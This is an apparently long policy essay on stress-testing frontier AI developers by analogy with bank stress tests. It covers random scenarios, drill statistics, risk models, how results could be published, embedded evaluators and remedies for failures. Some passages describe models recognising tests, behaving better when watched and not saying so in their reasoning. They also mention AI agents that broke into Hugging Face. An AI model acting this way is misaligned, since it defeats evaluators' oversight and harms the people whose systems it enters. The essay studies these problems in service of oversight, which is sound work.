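Uniform defences have more mixed effects for AI developers. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of missing a certain kind of intrusion. If their defences are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is 41%. If they all buy the same alarm system to pass the same test, both chances are 10%. Identical defences would therefore give worse odds to a thief who needs only one frontier model, but much better odds to someone trying to disable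 every major AI service at once. A supervisor worried about simultaneous outages could prescribe the attack but let each company choose its own defences.

### Which remedies would work?

The simplest remedy for narrow preparation is to choose the scenario at random. A supervisor could publish twelve scenarios, draw one on the day of the test, and give it to every developer at the same time. A company that had prepared for only three would have a 25% chance of passing, and less than a 2% chance of passing three yearly tests in a row. Keeping the scenarios completely secret would be harder, because there are few experts and they often move between companies, evaluators and government.

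A random draw would not stop a model from noticing that its surroundings are artificial. Evaluators could make this harder by basing tests on records of real work, with the same tools, interruptions and untidy files. They could also make a test more or less obvious and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

Unannounced drills make it harder to look good only on the test date. Nuclear plants need notice of mock attacks for safety reasons, but a supervisor could safely call an AI developer's emergency number at three in the morning without warning. Supervisors could also measure performance over a longer period. If the invented bank holds fewer loans for only five days of a 90-day quarter, its risk-weighted assets average $59.7 billion, and its ratio rises from 10% to just 10.05%. Similarly, a supervisor could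 check how quickly an AI developer responded to every serious alert in a quarter.

Resident examiners would notice if the best engineers were on call only during drills. But the examiners might come to see things the company's way, or hope to work there later. Moving them to another company every two or three years would reduce this risk, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

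Real incidents are harder for a company to stage than any other evidence. OpenAI took ten days in July 2026 to find and shut down every version of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. If it had filed a plan promising to do so within an hour, the incident would have shown the supervisor that the plan was wrong. Records of real use can also reveal that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In the invented example above, a misbehaviour rate of 5% in real use and 1.4% in tests would be a clear warning. But the records can only reveal this if monitors catch the misbehaviour.

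Penalties for failed plans work only if checks are frequent. Suppose a company saves $30 million a year by promising a response team that doesn't exist. If only a real incident would expose this, and such incidents happen once in 100 years, the penalty would have to exceed $3 billion to outweigh the savings. If the supervisor also holds an unannounced drill every two years on average, a penalty of a little over $60 million would be enough.

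Bank regulators have penalised poor plans without waiting for a crisis. In 2016 they rejected five large American banks' plans for going bankrupt without a government rescue. Wells Fargo failed to fix its plan by the deadline, so they barred it from buying non-bank businesses until it did.

A supervisor could instead reduce the reward for gaming the test. Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that Barr would separate banks' capital levels from their test results. Tarullo reluctantly leans toward this too, because supervisors could then vary the tests more freely. He also expects that the Federal Reserve and the banks would pay less attention to a test with lower stakes. At an AI developer, the executives who can order a shutdown could skip the drill and send their deputies.

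## What does passing a scenario say about how likely a catastrophe is?

If a developer passes a test without special preparations, and its model behaves as it would outside the test, the company can probably handle the event in the scenario. That is useful to know, but a government also wants to know how likely a catastrophe is, and it can learn only a small part of that from a pass.

### One term in a long sum

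The yearly risk of a catastrophe is roughly a sum over every event that could cause one. Each event contributes the chance that it happens, multiplied by the chance that the defences against it fail:

yearly risk = p₁ × f₁ + p₂ × f₂ + p₃ × f₃ + …

If the first event is a serious attempt to steal a model, p₁ is the chance of such an attempt this year and f₁ is the chance that the company fails to stop it. Passing a test on theft is evidence that f₁ is low. The supervisor staged the attack, so the result is not evidence about p₁. Nor is it evidence about the rest of the sum, which includes events nobody has thought of.

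The numbers in a formula like this have to come from elsewhere, however detailed the scenarios are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) breaks down how an AI catastrophe could lead to extinction or a permanent loss of human control, but calls this breakdown "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate".

In the invented example below, the events on a supervisor's list have a combined 2% chance of happening each year, and defences fail half the time. A successful testing programme cuts the failure rate for listed events to 10% and leaves everything else unchanged. The example has two versions because nobody knows how likely the unlisted events are.

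| | Risk from listed events | Risk from unlisted events | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted events have a 1% chance, before the programme | 2% × 50% = 1.0% | 1% × 50% = 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Unlisted events have a 1% chance, after the programme | 2% × 10% = 0.2% | 1% × 50% = 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Unlisted events have a 4% chance, before the programme | 2% × 50% = 1.0% | 4% × 50% = 2.0% | 3.0% |
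| Unlisted events have a 4% chance, after the programme | 2% × 10% = 0.2% | 4% × 50% = 2.0% | 2.2% |

The programme removes 0.8 percentage points of risk in both versions, so a government could reasonably decide it was worth the money without knowing anything about the unlisted events. But the remaining risk is three times as high in one version as in the other, and the test results would be identical in both, so nobody could tell from the results which version was true.

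The programme might also affect unlisted events. A response team that has practised for a theft would probably cope better with an unlisted event. But a company might move staff from general security to preparing for the tested scenarios. If that raised the failure rate for unlisted events from 50% to 70% in the 4% version, it would cancel the whole benefit.

The chance of a listed event can also change. If better models made the listed events five times as likely, the risk from them would be 10% × 10%, or 1%, the same as before the programme began, even though the developers still passed every test.

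### Ten passes in a row

The 10% failure rate in the example is hard to establish. A developer with a true failure rate of 26% would still pass ten independent drills of the same event about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ten passes in a row therefore rule out failure rates above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 passes in a row, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Each event on the list needs its own series of drills.

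Tests of AI models have the same problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all ten attempts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April, succeeded in two and six of ten attempts respectively. The paper puts Opus 4.6's success rate below 5%, but ten failures alone are too few to establish that. The paper's interval for GPT-5.5's success rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

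These results also depend on how much computing the models could use, which was limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million had improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so Anterola and colleagues warn that a model that failed all ten attempts might succeed with a higher limit. Similarly, a developer that defeats mock attackers who have $5 million to spend has not shown that it would defeat attackers with $50 million.

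Real drills are also seldom independent, because the same staff usually take part, use the same tools and phone list, and remember the last drill. Suppose a company's on-call system always works on weekdays and never at weekends. If the supervisor holds every drill on a weekday, the company will pass them all. But if real incidents are equally likely on any day, it will fail in two out of seven, or 29%, which is above the 26% upper limit that ten passes appeared to set. Only a weekend drill would expose the problem, however many weekday drills the supervisor adds.

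Passes also go out of date, because each is evidence about the developer as it was at the time of the drill. By the time a developer has completed 29 drills, it will probably have replaced its best model several times and lost some of the people who took part in the early drills.

### What a failure adds

A failed drill can be more informative than a passed one. Suppose half of all developers are well prepared and fail 5% of drills, while the other half are badly prepared and fail 50%. Before any test, a supervisor should give a developer a 50% chance of being well prepared. A pass raises that chance to 66%, and a failure cuts it to 9%. The failure changes the estimate more because badly prepared developers often pass, but well-prepared ones rarely fail.

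A failure also shows what to fix. If the investigators could not reach the cloud provider, somebody can correct the phone number the same day. That repair helps with many other events, including some not on the list, because nearly all of them would require a call to the cloud provider. A pass is weaker evidence about other events, because a response needs more than one working part, and a single broken one can be enough to ruin it.

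A company might fail a drill even if it could handle a real attack, because the referees made a mistake or the scenario gave the attackers powers that no real attacker has. One failure in ten drills is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 0.3% and 45%, so it doesn't measure the rate much better than ten passes do. It also isn't evidence about how likely the event is.

Anterola and colleagues propose a safety threshold that relies on this asymmetry. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's success rate on the 32-step attack was distinguishable from zero. They require the lower end of the statistical interval to be above zero so that developers don't act on one lucky attempt, but with the method they name, a single success in ten attempts meets that condition. The rule still seems sensible, since one success shows that the model can complete the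 attack.

### Who needs the probabilities?

Mengesha's registry lets companies share their response plans even if they disagree about how likely each event is. He argues that people who plan from a forecast under deep uncertainty either get stuck because they cannot agree on the assumptions or find that their plan fails when the future turns out differently. But two of his other claims depend on at least rough probabilities. He writes that prevention remains the best investment against existential risk in expected-value terms, and that taking failures seriously changes where extra effort would do the most good.

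Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to attach a likelihood and a loss to every scenario, as in the *Dark Speculation* model described earlier. This is partly because a vivid story can have too much influence on its own. They warn that imagining the end of the world should not by itself lead a government to adopt the strictest possible regulation. The total across scenarios still leaves out events that nobody has imagined, and they acknowledge that analysts who have written many scenarios may become overconfident about what remains.

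Their method can also make the official estimate rise when the true risk falls. In the 4% version of the example above, suppose the scenario writers add previously unlisted events with a combined 1% chance, and developers prepare for them as well as they did for the other listed events. The listed events now have a combined 3% chance, and so do the unlisted ones. The true risk falls from 2.2% to 3% × 10% + 3% × 50%, or 1.8%. But the official estimate, which covers only listed events, rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. A minister who saw only the official figure might conclude that the risk had risen.

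The EU Code calls for providers to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, though a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, an essay in favour of the Code, nevertheless describes this as quantifying the risk and calls the Code's risk modelling and estimation a major advance on current practice. It may well be an advance, but providers must also decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, and a provider that rates four risks as "moderate" has no obvious way to combine those ratings. The text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces suggests basing the safety margin partly on how accurate similar assessments have been, but there is hardly any record of this.

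All three positions give scenarios an important role, but they differ over who should estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe. Mengesha's registry can work without an estimate, Carpenter and colleagues would use underwriters who did not write the scenario, and the Code relies on the company that wants to release the model. The positions also concern different decisions. Two companies can agree on whom to call in an emergency without knowing how likely it is, but anyone deciding whether to release a model has to consider the likelihood, because releasing it amounts to treating the risk as small enough.

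Many decisions fall in between, and for these a break-even calculation may be enough. The response team in an earlier example cost $30 million a year and would prevent $8 billion of harm if the incident occurred, so hiring it is worthwhile for society if the yearly chance of the incident is above about 0.4%. People who put that chance at 0.5% and 5% can agree to hire the team. If their estimates were 0.1% and 1%, they would have to argue about the probability.

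### Models that turn scenarios into numbers

It is unclear whether anyone can estimate these probabilities well enough to be useful. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available methods and held a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They found no consensus on what counts as "state of the art" risk modelling, which the Code requires providers to use.

The review traces the approach to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. This works only if engineers can list the possible failures beforehand, which is much harder for an AI system that people use for almost anything. Even with a list, the estimate can be wrong. The 1975 study is probably the government report mentioned earlier, whose estimate of the accident rate was one-fiftieth of the nuclear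 insurers'.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) probably has the most detailed results for AI so far. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, it multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through each step of the attack, such as breaking in and then spreading through the network.

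They first estimated these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses, and a computer drew numbers from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 raised the estimated risk. The largest increase was in phishing, where AI helps criminals write convincing personal emails. No single factor explained all the increases. The estimated risk fell for espionage by top states and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the estimators expected AI tools to hinder the attackers. Murray and colleagues also attribute part of the fall to the estimators giving narrower ranges than the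 original ones, so the fall may not mean much.

Human experts assessed AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts, and one human checked its answers for implausible values.

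In the scenario that both groups assessed, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, two that are each 70% lower make the total about eleven times smaller. In some cases the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI's. The humans were not always reliable either. One estimated that there would be a third as many attackers with AI assistance as without it, apparently having overlooked the original figure.

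Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, which is clearly right. They hope that publishing the numbers will at least show experts where they disagree. That benefit slightly weakens Mengesha's objection to forecasts, because experts who see they differ mainly over the number of attackers have something specific to investigate.

The models also go out of date, as scenarios do. When the researchers ran them, the best AI solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks. By July 2026, the best AI solved about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues. On Cybench at least, that is close to the study's hypothetical future in which AI can do every task in both benchmarks. The study's risk estimate for that future was significantly higher.

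### Where a test result would fit

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI model. Their calculation therefore has no step at which a developer could detect the attackers or close their accounts, so it cannot use the result of a stress test. Anterola and colleagues include such a step. They estimate the extra harm from AI in much the same way, then multiply it by a number for how exposed the model is, which is 1 for public access and lower for tighter access.

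The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. On its central assumptions, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the level with public access to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that full public access to a model that can carry out the whole attack would add about $67 billion in harm a year. If cybercrime cost only $100 billion, the low end of the estimate, it would still add about $13 billion. But the paper's inputs for attack volumes, success rates and exposure are its authors' own illustrative values, and the paper does not claim that any existing safeguards achieve the 1.5%.

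If exposure simply meant the share of criminals' attempts that get past a model's safeguards, a supervisor could test it, and about 200 blocked attempts in a row would show that it was below 1.5%. Testers can make 200 attempts in an afternoon, though attempts by the same people using the same tricks would not be independent. No company could hold 200 drills of its response to a theft, so stress tests can estimate the failure rate of automatic safeguards much better than that of the people who have to act when those safeguards fail.

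Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to produce a usable number. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that cyber models can draw on decades of information about real attacks. But that information may be least helpful for the severe attacks that matter most. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a review that found a serious lack of data on rare, costly attacks, partly because many victims don't disclose them. Unlike ordinary ransomware attacks, the catastrophes in a supervisor's scenarios are too rare for anyone to estimate their likelihood by counting past cases.

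### Looking for what is not on the list

Modelling more scenarios would give a correct estimate of total risk only if the scenarios covered everything important without overlapping. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the method behind the nine cyber models, suggests dividing each area of risk into representative scenarios and modelling each one separately.

Experts find even broad categories of AI risk hard to separate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged how severe 24 AI risks would be if nobody added new safeguards. They rated "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" among the most severe, but the paper notes that an AI helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

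Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues meant to find missing events more systematically. It starts from the features of an AI system, such as its abilities, knowledge and the tools it can use, instead of from familiar scenarios. Assessors work forwards from each feature to the harm it might cause, and backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. They then give each risk a broad band instead of a single probability. This should turn up some events that a scenario writer would miss, but nobody can say what share of the total it finds.

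For loss of control, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* tries methods that don't use probabilities. One maps who is supposed to control what, then looks for ways an instruction could be missing, late or wrong. Another looks for dangers that build up through small variations in everyday work, without any single failure. OpenAI's trouble in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in was partly of this second kind.

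## What should be published, and what should happen to a company that fails?

A test result can be useful even if it provides little information about the total risk of a catastrophe, as long as it reaches somebody who can act on it. Suppose that during a test, a supervisor tells a developer that criminals are using its model to attack hospitals and gives it two hours to cut off all access to the model, but the developer needs two days. Both hospitals and criminals would find that result useful.

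### Five ways to publish one failure

Each scheme described so far would handle this result differently. In the invented example below, four other developers took the same test and needed 1, 2, 3 and 5 hours.

| What the supervisor publishes | What readers learn | Who can act on it | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named results, as for American banks | This developer took 48 hours and the limit was 2 | Customers, investors and lawmakers | How long attackers would have |
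| Themes only, as in the Bank of England's resilience test | Some developers struggled to find every copy of a model | Other developers, who can check for the same weakness | Little |
| Anonymised totals, as in the terrorism data call | Five developers took 1 to 48 hours, with a median of 3 | Lawmakers deciding whether a rule is needed | Possibly the name, since there are only five |
| The scenario but not the plans, as in Mengesha's registry | The scenario exists | The authority and the other organisations with plans | Little, unless the plans leak |
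| A summary by the company, as under the EU Code | The company can restrict its models promptly | Hardly anyone | Whatever the company chooses |

Naming the developer gives the most people a reason to act. A hospital that knew a developer needed 48 hours to switch off its model could limit what the model may do on its network, or switch to the developer that needed one hour. But an attacker would also learn how long a campaign could last, whereas a bank's projected loss is no use to a robber. Competitors would gain much less, because knowing how slowly another developer switches off a model doesn't help them train a better one.

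Anonymity works better for hundreds of insurers than for five developers. Readers would probably guess that the slowest developer was the one that had been in the news for a similar incident, and they might be wrong.

A supervisor could combine these models by publishing which developers failed and when they will be retested. It could share the times and causes only with each developer, its cloud providers and its most exposed customers, then publish the rest after the repair. Attackers would still learn that a weakness existed, but not how to exploit it.

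### What share prices show about published bank results

Economists have tried to measure whether investors learn anything from bank stress tests, mostly with event studies. An event study compares how a share moved on the day of the news with how it would be expected to move given the market as a whole. If a bank's shares usually rise by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%, but fall by 2% on a day when the market rises by 1%, the "abnormal return" is −3.2%.

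*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) applied this method to the 2009 test and found that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected had worse abnormal returns.

A simple average can hide such effects. If one bank's abnormal return is −3.2% and another's is +3.2%, the average is zero, although investors learned something about both. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner therefore ignored the direction of price movements in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017). They found unusually large movements and unusually heavy trading around the results, particularly for riskier banks with more debt. They found no evidence for the common worry that publication makes private analysts do less research.

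Published results may become less informative as a test becomes routine. Glasserman and Tangirala found in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2015) that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated, so anyone who had read the 2013 results could have predicted most of the 2014 results.

These studies have a serious limit: a price movement shows that investors changed their minds, not that the test was right. Petrella and Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as Information Producers*, found that the 2011 European test gave investors valuable information, yet Dexia passed that test shortly before its break-up. Other news on the same day can also move prices. In 2009, investors were reacting to the government's promise of capital as well as to the test results.

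Share prices would be a worse guide for AI developers than for banks. A bank's loss in a stress test falls first on its shareholders, while most of the harm from a slow shutdown would fall on the hospitals. Investors might therefore react little to the 48 hours, but that would not show that the hospitals are safe.

### What AI evaluators may publish

The closest existing practice for AI is private agreements between developers and outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under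 discussion was to bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once. That would protect secrets but make it harder to compare how two companies handle the same scenario.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything itself, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the company cannot veto the team's findings but can require redactions within predefined categories, and that it decides what belongs in each.

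METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. The work began in August, before the announcement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which seems broader than the October terms allow. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

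*METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI programmers, adds that partway through the evaluation Anthropic dropped a check, included in the contract, of how it allocated its computing power. METR also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was desirable. The narrower October terms might not have helped much, because Anthropic considers information about computing power and training sensitive.

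Outsiders who read the private evidence can still correct a company's own summary, as METR did with Anthropic's August claim of a speedup below two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Similarly, a developer's summary saying only that the shutdown test "did not fully meet" the two-hour limit would be accurate but would omit how far the result was from the limit.

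In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a "responsible disclosure" period, and OpenAI can ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project. METR has also tried a different approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what METR could disclose in a single public report.

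| Arrangement | What the company can withhold | What the evaluator can still say |
|---|---|---|
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence |
| Anthropic's October terms for METR | Material in set categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Its findings, without a veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions limited its conclusions |
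| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
| METR's report on four developers | Whatever the company doesn't approve | Whether important information is missing |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo Research from publishing what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo during a stress test that nobody on the night shift could order a shutdown, Apollo might be able to publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

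Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's agents were running on such a model when they broke into Hugging Face, so the public could miss the most important results. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members could act on them. But that committee is part of the organisation being assessed, and no public authority is listed as a recipient.

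NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce agrees that it does not have comparable access. Mowshowitz also considers the promise unmet, but is glad that credible assessors are doing useful work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

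Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. She writes that the science of loss of control is young and that companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could check. This is a strong objection to redacting the evidence on research acceleration, which experts could interpret in several ways. It applies less to a shutdown test, because readers need little expertise to compare 48 hours with two, provided the supervisor publishes the rules for starting and stopping the clock.

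### What could play the part of capital?

Even complete publication doesn't fix the problems evaluators find, and evaluators have no power to require a fix. A bank that falls short in a stress test, by contrast, must raise capital whatever it thinks of the examiner. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. His conclusion that METR is no meaningful check seems too harsh, since METR's November report gave the public information that Anthropic's had not.

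Capital is a convenient remedy because it absorbs almost any loss, but an AI supervisor would have to find out what went wrong before choosing a remedy.

| Cause of the delay | Now (hours) | With more staff | With more staff and better controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching somebody who can order a shutdown | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Writing and checking the change that blocks requests | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
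| Finding and stopping copies outside the main service | 32 | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 48 | 21.25 | 1.75 |

More incident response staff would help a lot, but the company would still fail because it also needs a ready-made switch and an up-to-date register of every place the model runs, which may take months to build.

**Restricted access** is the best way to reduce the harm in the meantime. If the attacks do $10 million of damage an hour, a shutdown that takes 48 hours allows $480 million of damage. Confining the model to the main service would remove the 32-hour search and cut the damage to $160 million. Also switching off the model's ability to run code would cut it to $40 million, if that made attacks three-quarters less damaging. Honest customers would lose the same functions, so the supervisor should be ready to repeat the test quickly if the developer has good reason to think the referees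 made a mistake.

**Delaying the release of the next model** would give managers a strong reason to fix the problem quickly, much as a ban on dividends does at a bank. It would also stop the problem from spreading to a more capable model. But it would do nothing about the model already in use, and the developer could still run the next one internally.

Stronger security is the right remedy for a company that fails a test on theft. But this scenario involves no theft, and extra permission checks on the servers might slow the shutdown.

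**Insurance** would compensate some of the victims but would not speed up the shutdown. An insurer might charge a slow company more, but specialist AI cover of $25 million to $50 million per customer is small compared with $480 million.

**A bond** would suit this failure better than it suits the filed plans discussed earlier, where a company could dispute whether its trigger had occurred. The developer could put up $100 million and forfeit it if it still needed more than two hours in an unannounced retest six months later. That leaves little to dispute, though a very rich company might prefer to lose the money rather than fix the problem.

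A sensible supervisor would first restrict access to the model, then agree on a dated repair plan, and hold back the next release if the company failed the retest. The 2009 bank timetable, 30 days for a plan and six months to carry it out, seems reasonable here too. The supervisor would need legal powers to enforce these steps. The European Commission can already ask a provider to restrict a model, and the main American bills would let the government block one. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access, which is different from giving a supervisor these powers. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

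### When the supervisor has no remedy ready

Suppose better controls will take three months to build, and the supervisor doesn't dare restrict the riskiest functions because so many hospitals and banks rely on them. If it announces the failure, attackers may rush to exploit it, and customers may all leave for a rival that lacks the capacity to serve them. If it keeps quiet, hospitals will go on relying on a model that the supervisor knows nobody can stop in time, and the supervisor would find it hard to explain its silence after an attack.

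Whether to announce a failure depends on how much the announcement would change the chance of an attack and the damage an attack would do. In an invented example, the chance of an attack is 1% each month while the failure is secret, and an attack costs $480 million. Announcing the failure raises the monthly chance to 3%, but hospitals prepare, which halves the damage.

| | Time to repair | Expected damage |
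|---|---|---|
| Announced | 3 months | 3 × 3% × $240 million = $21.6 million |
| Secret, with a prompt repair | 3 months | 3 × 1% × $480 million = $14.4 million |
| Secret, with a slow repair | 12 months | 12 × 1% × $480 million = $57.6 million |

Secrecy is better here only if the company makes the repair within four and a half months. A company under no public pressure might well take longer, so a supervisor that keeps a failure secret also has to set a deadline.

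A supervisor that expects this dilemma may avoid it by writing an easier scenario. Judge had this worry about bank tests, and in 2009 government money for the weakest banks made a harsh test possible. Money would help less here, because it can't buy a working switch within days. Before the test, an AI supervisor would need to arrange other support, such as a limited version of the model that hospitals can use at once, spare capacity at other suppliers, and engineers it can lend to the company. It could run the first round as an exploratory test while it made these arrangements.

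The supervisor should also set the publication date before anyone takes the test, when nobody knows which company will want it moved. Security researchers who find a flaw in a company's software often set a date in advance too, commonly allowing about 90 days for a repair before they publish. The supervisor could allow one short extension if the repair was nearly finished.
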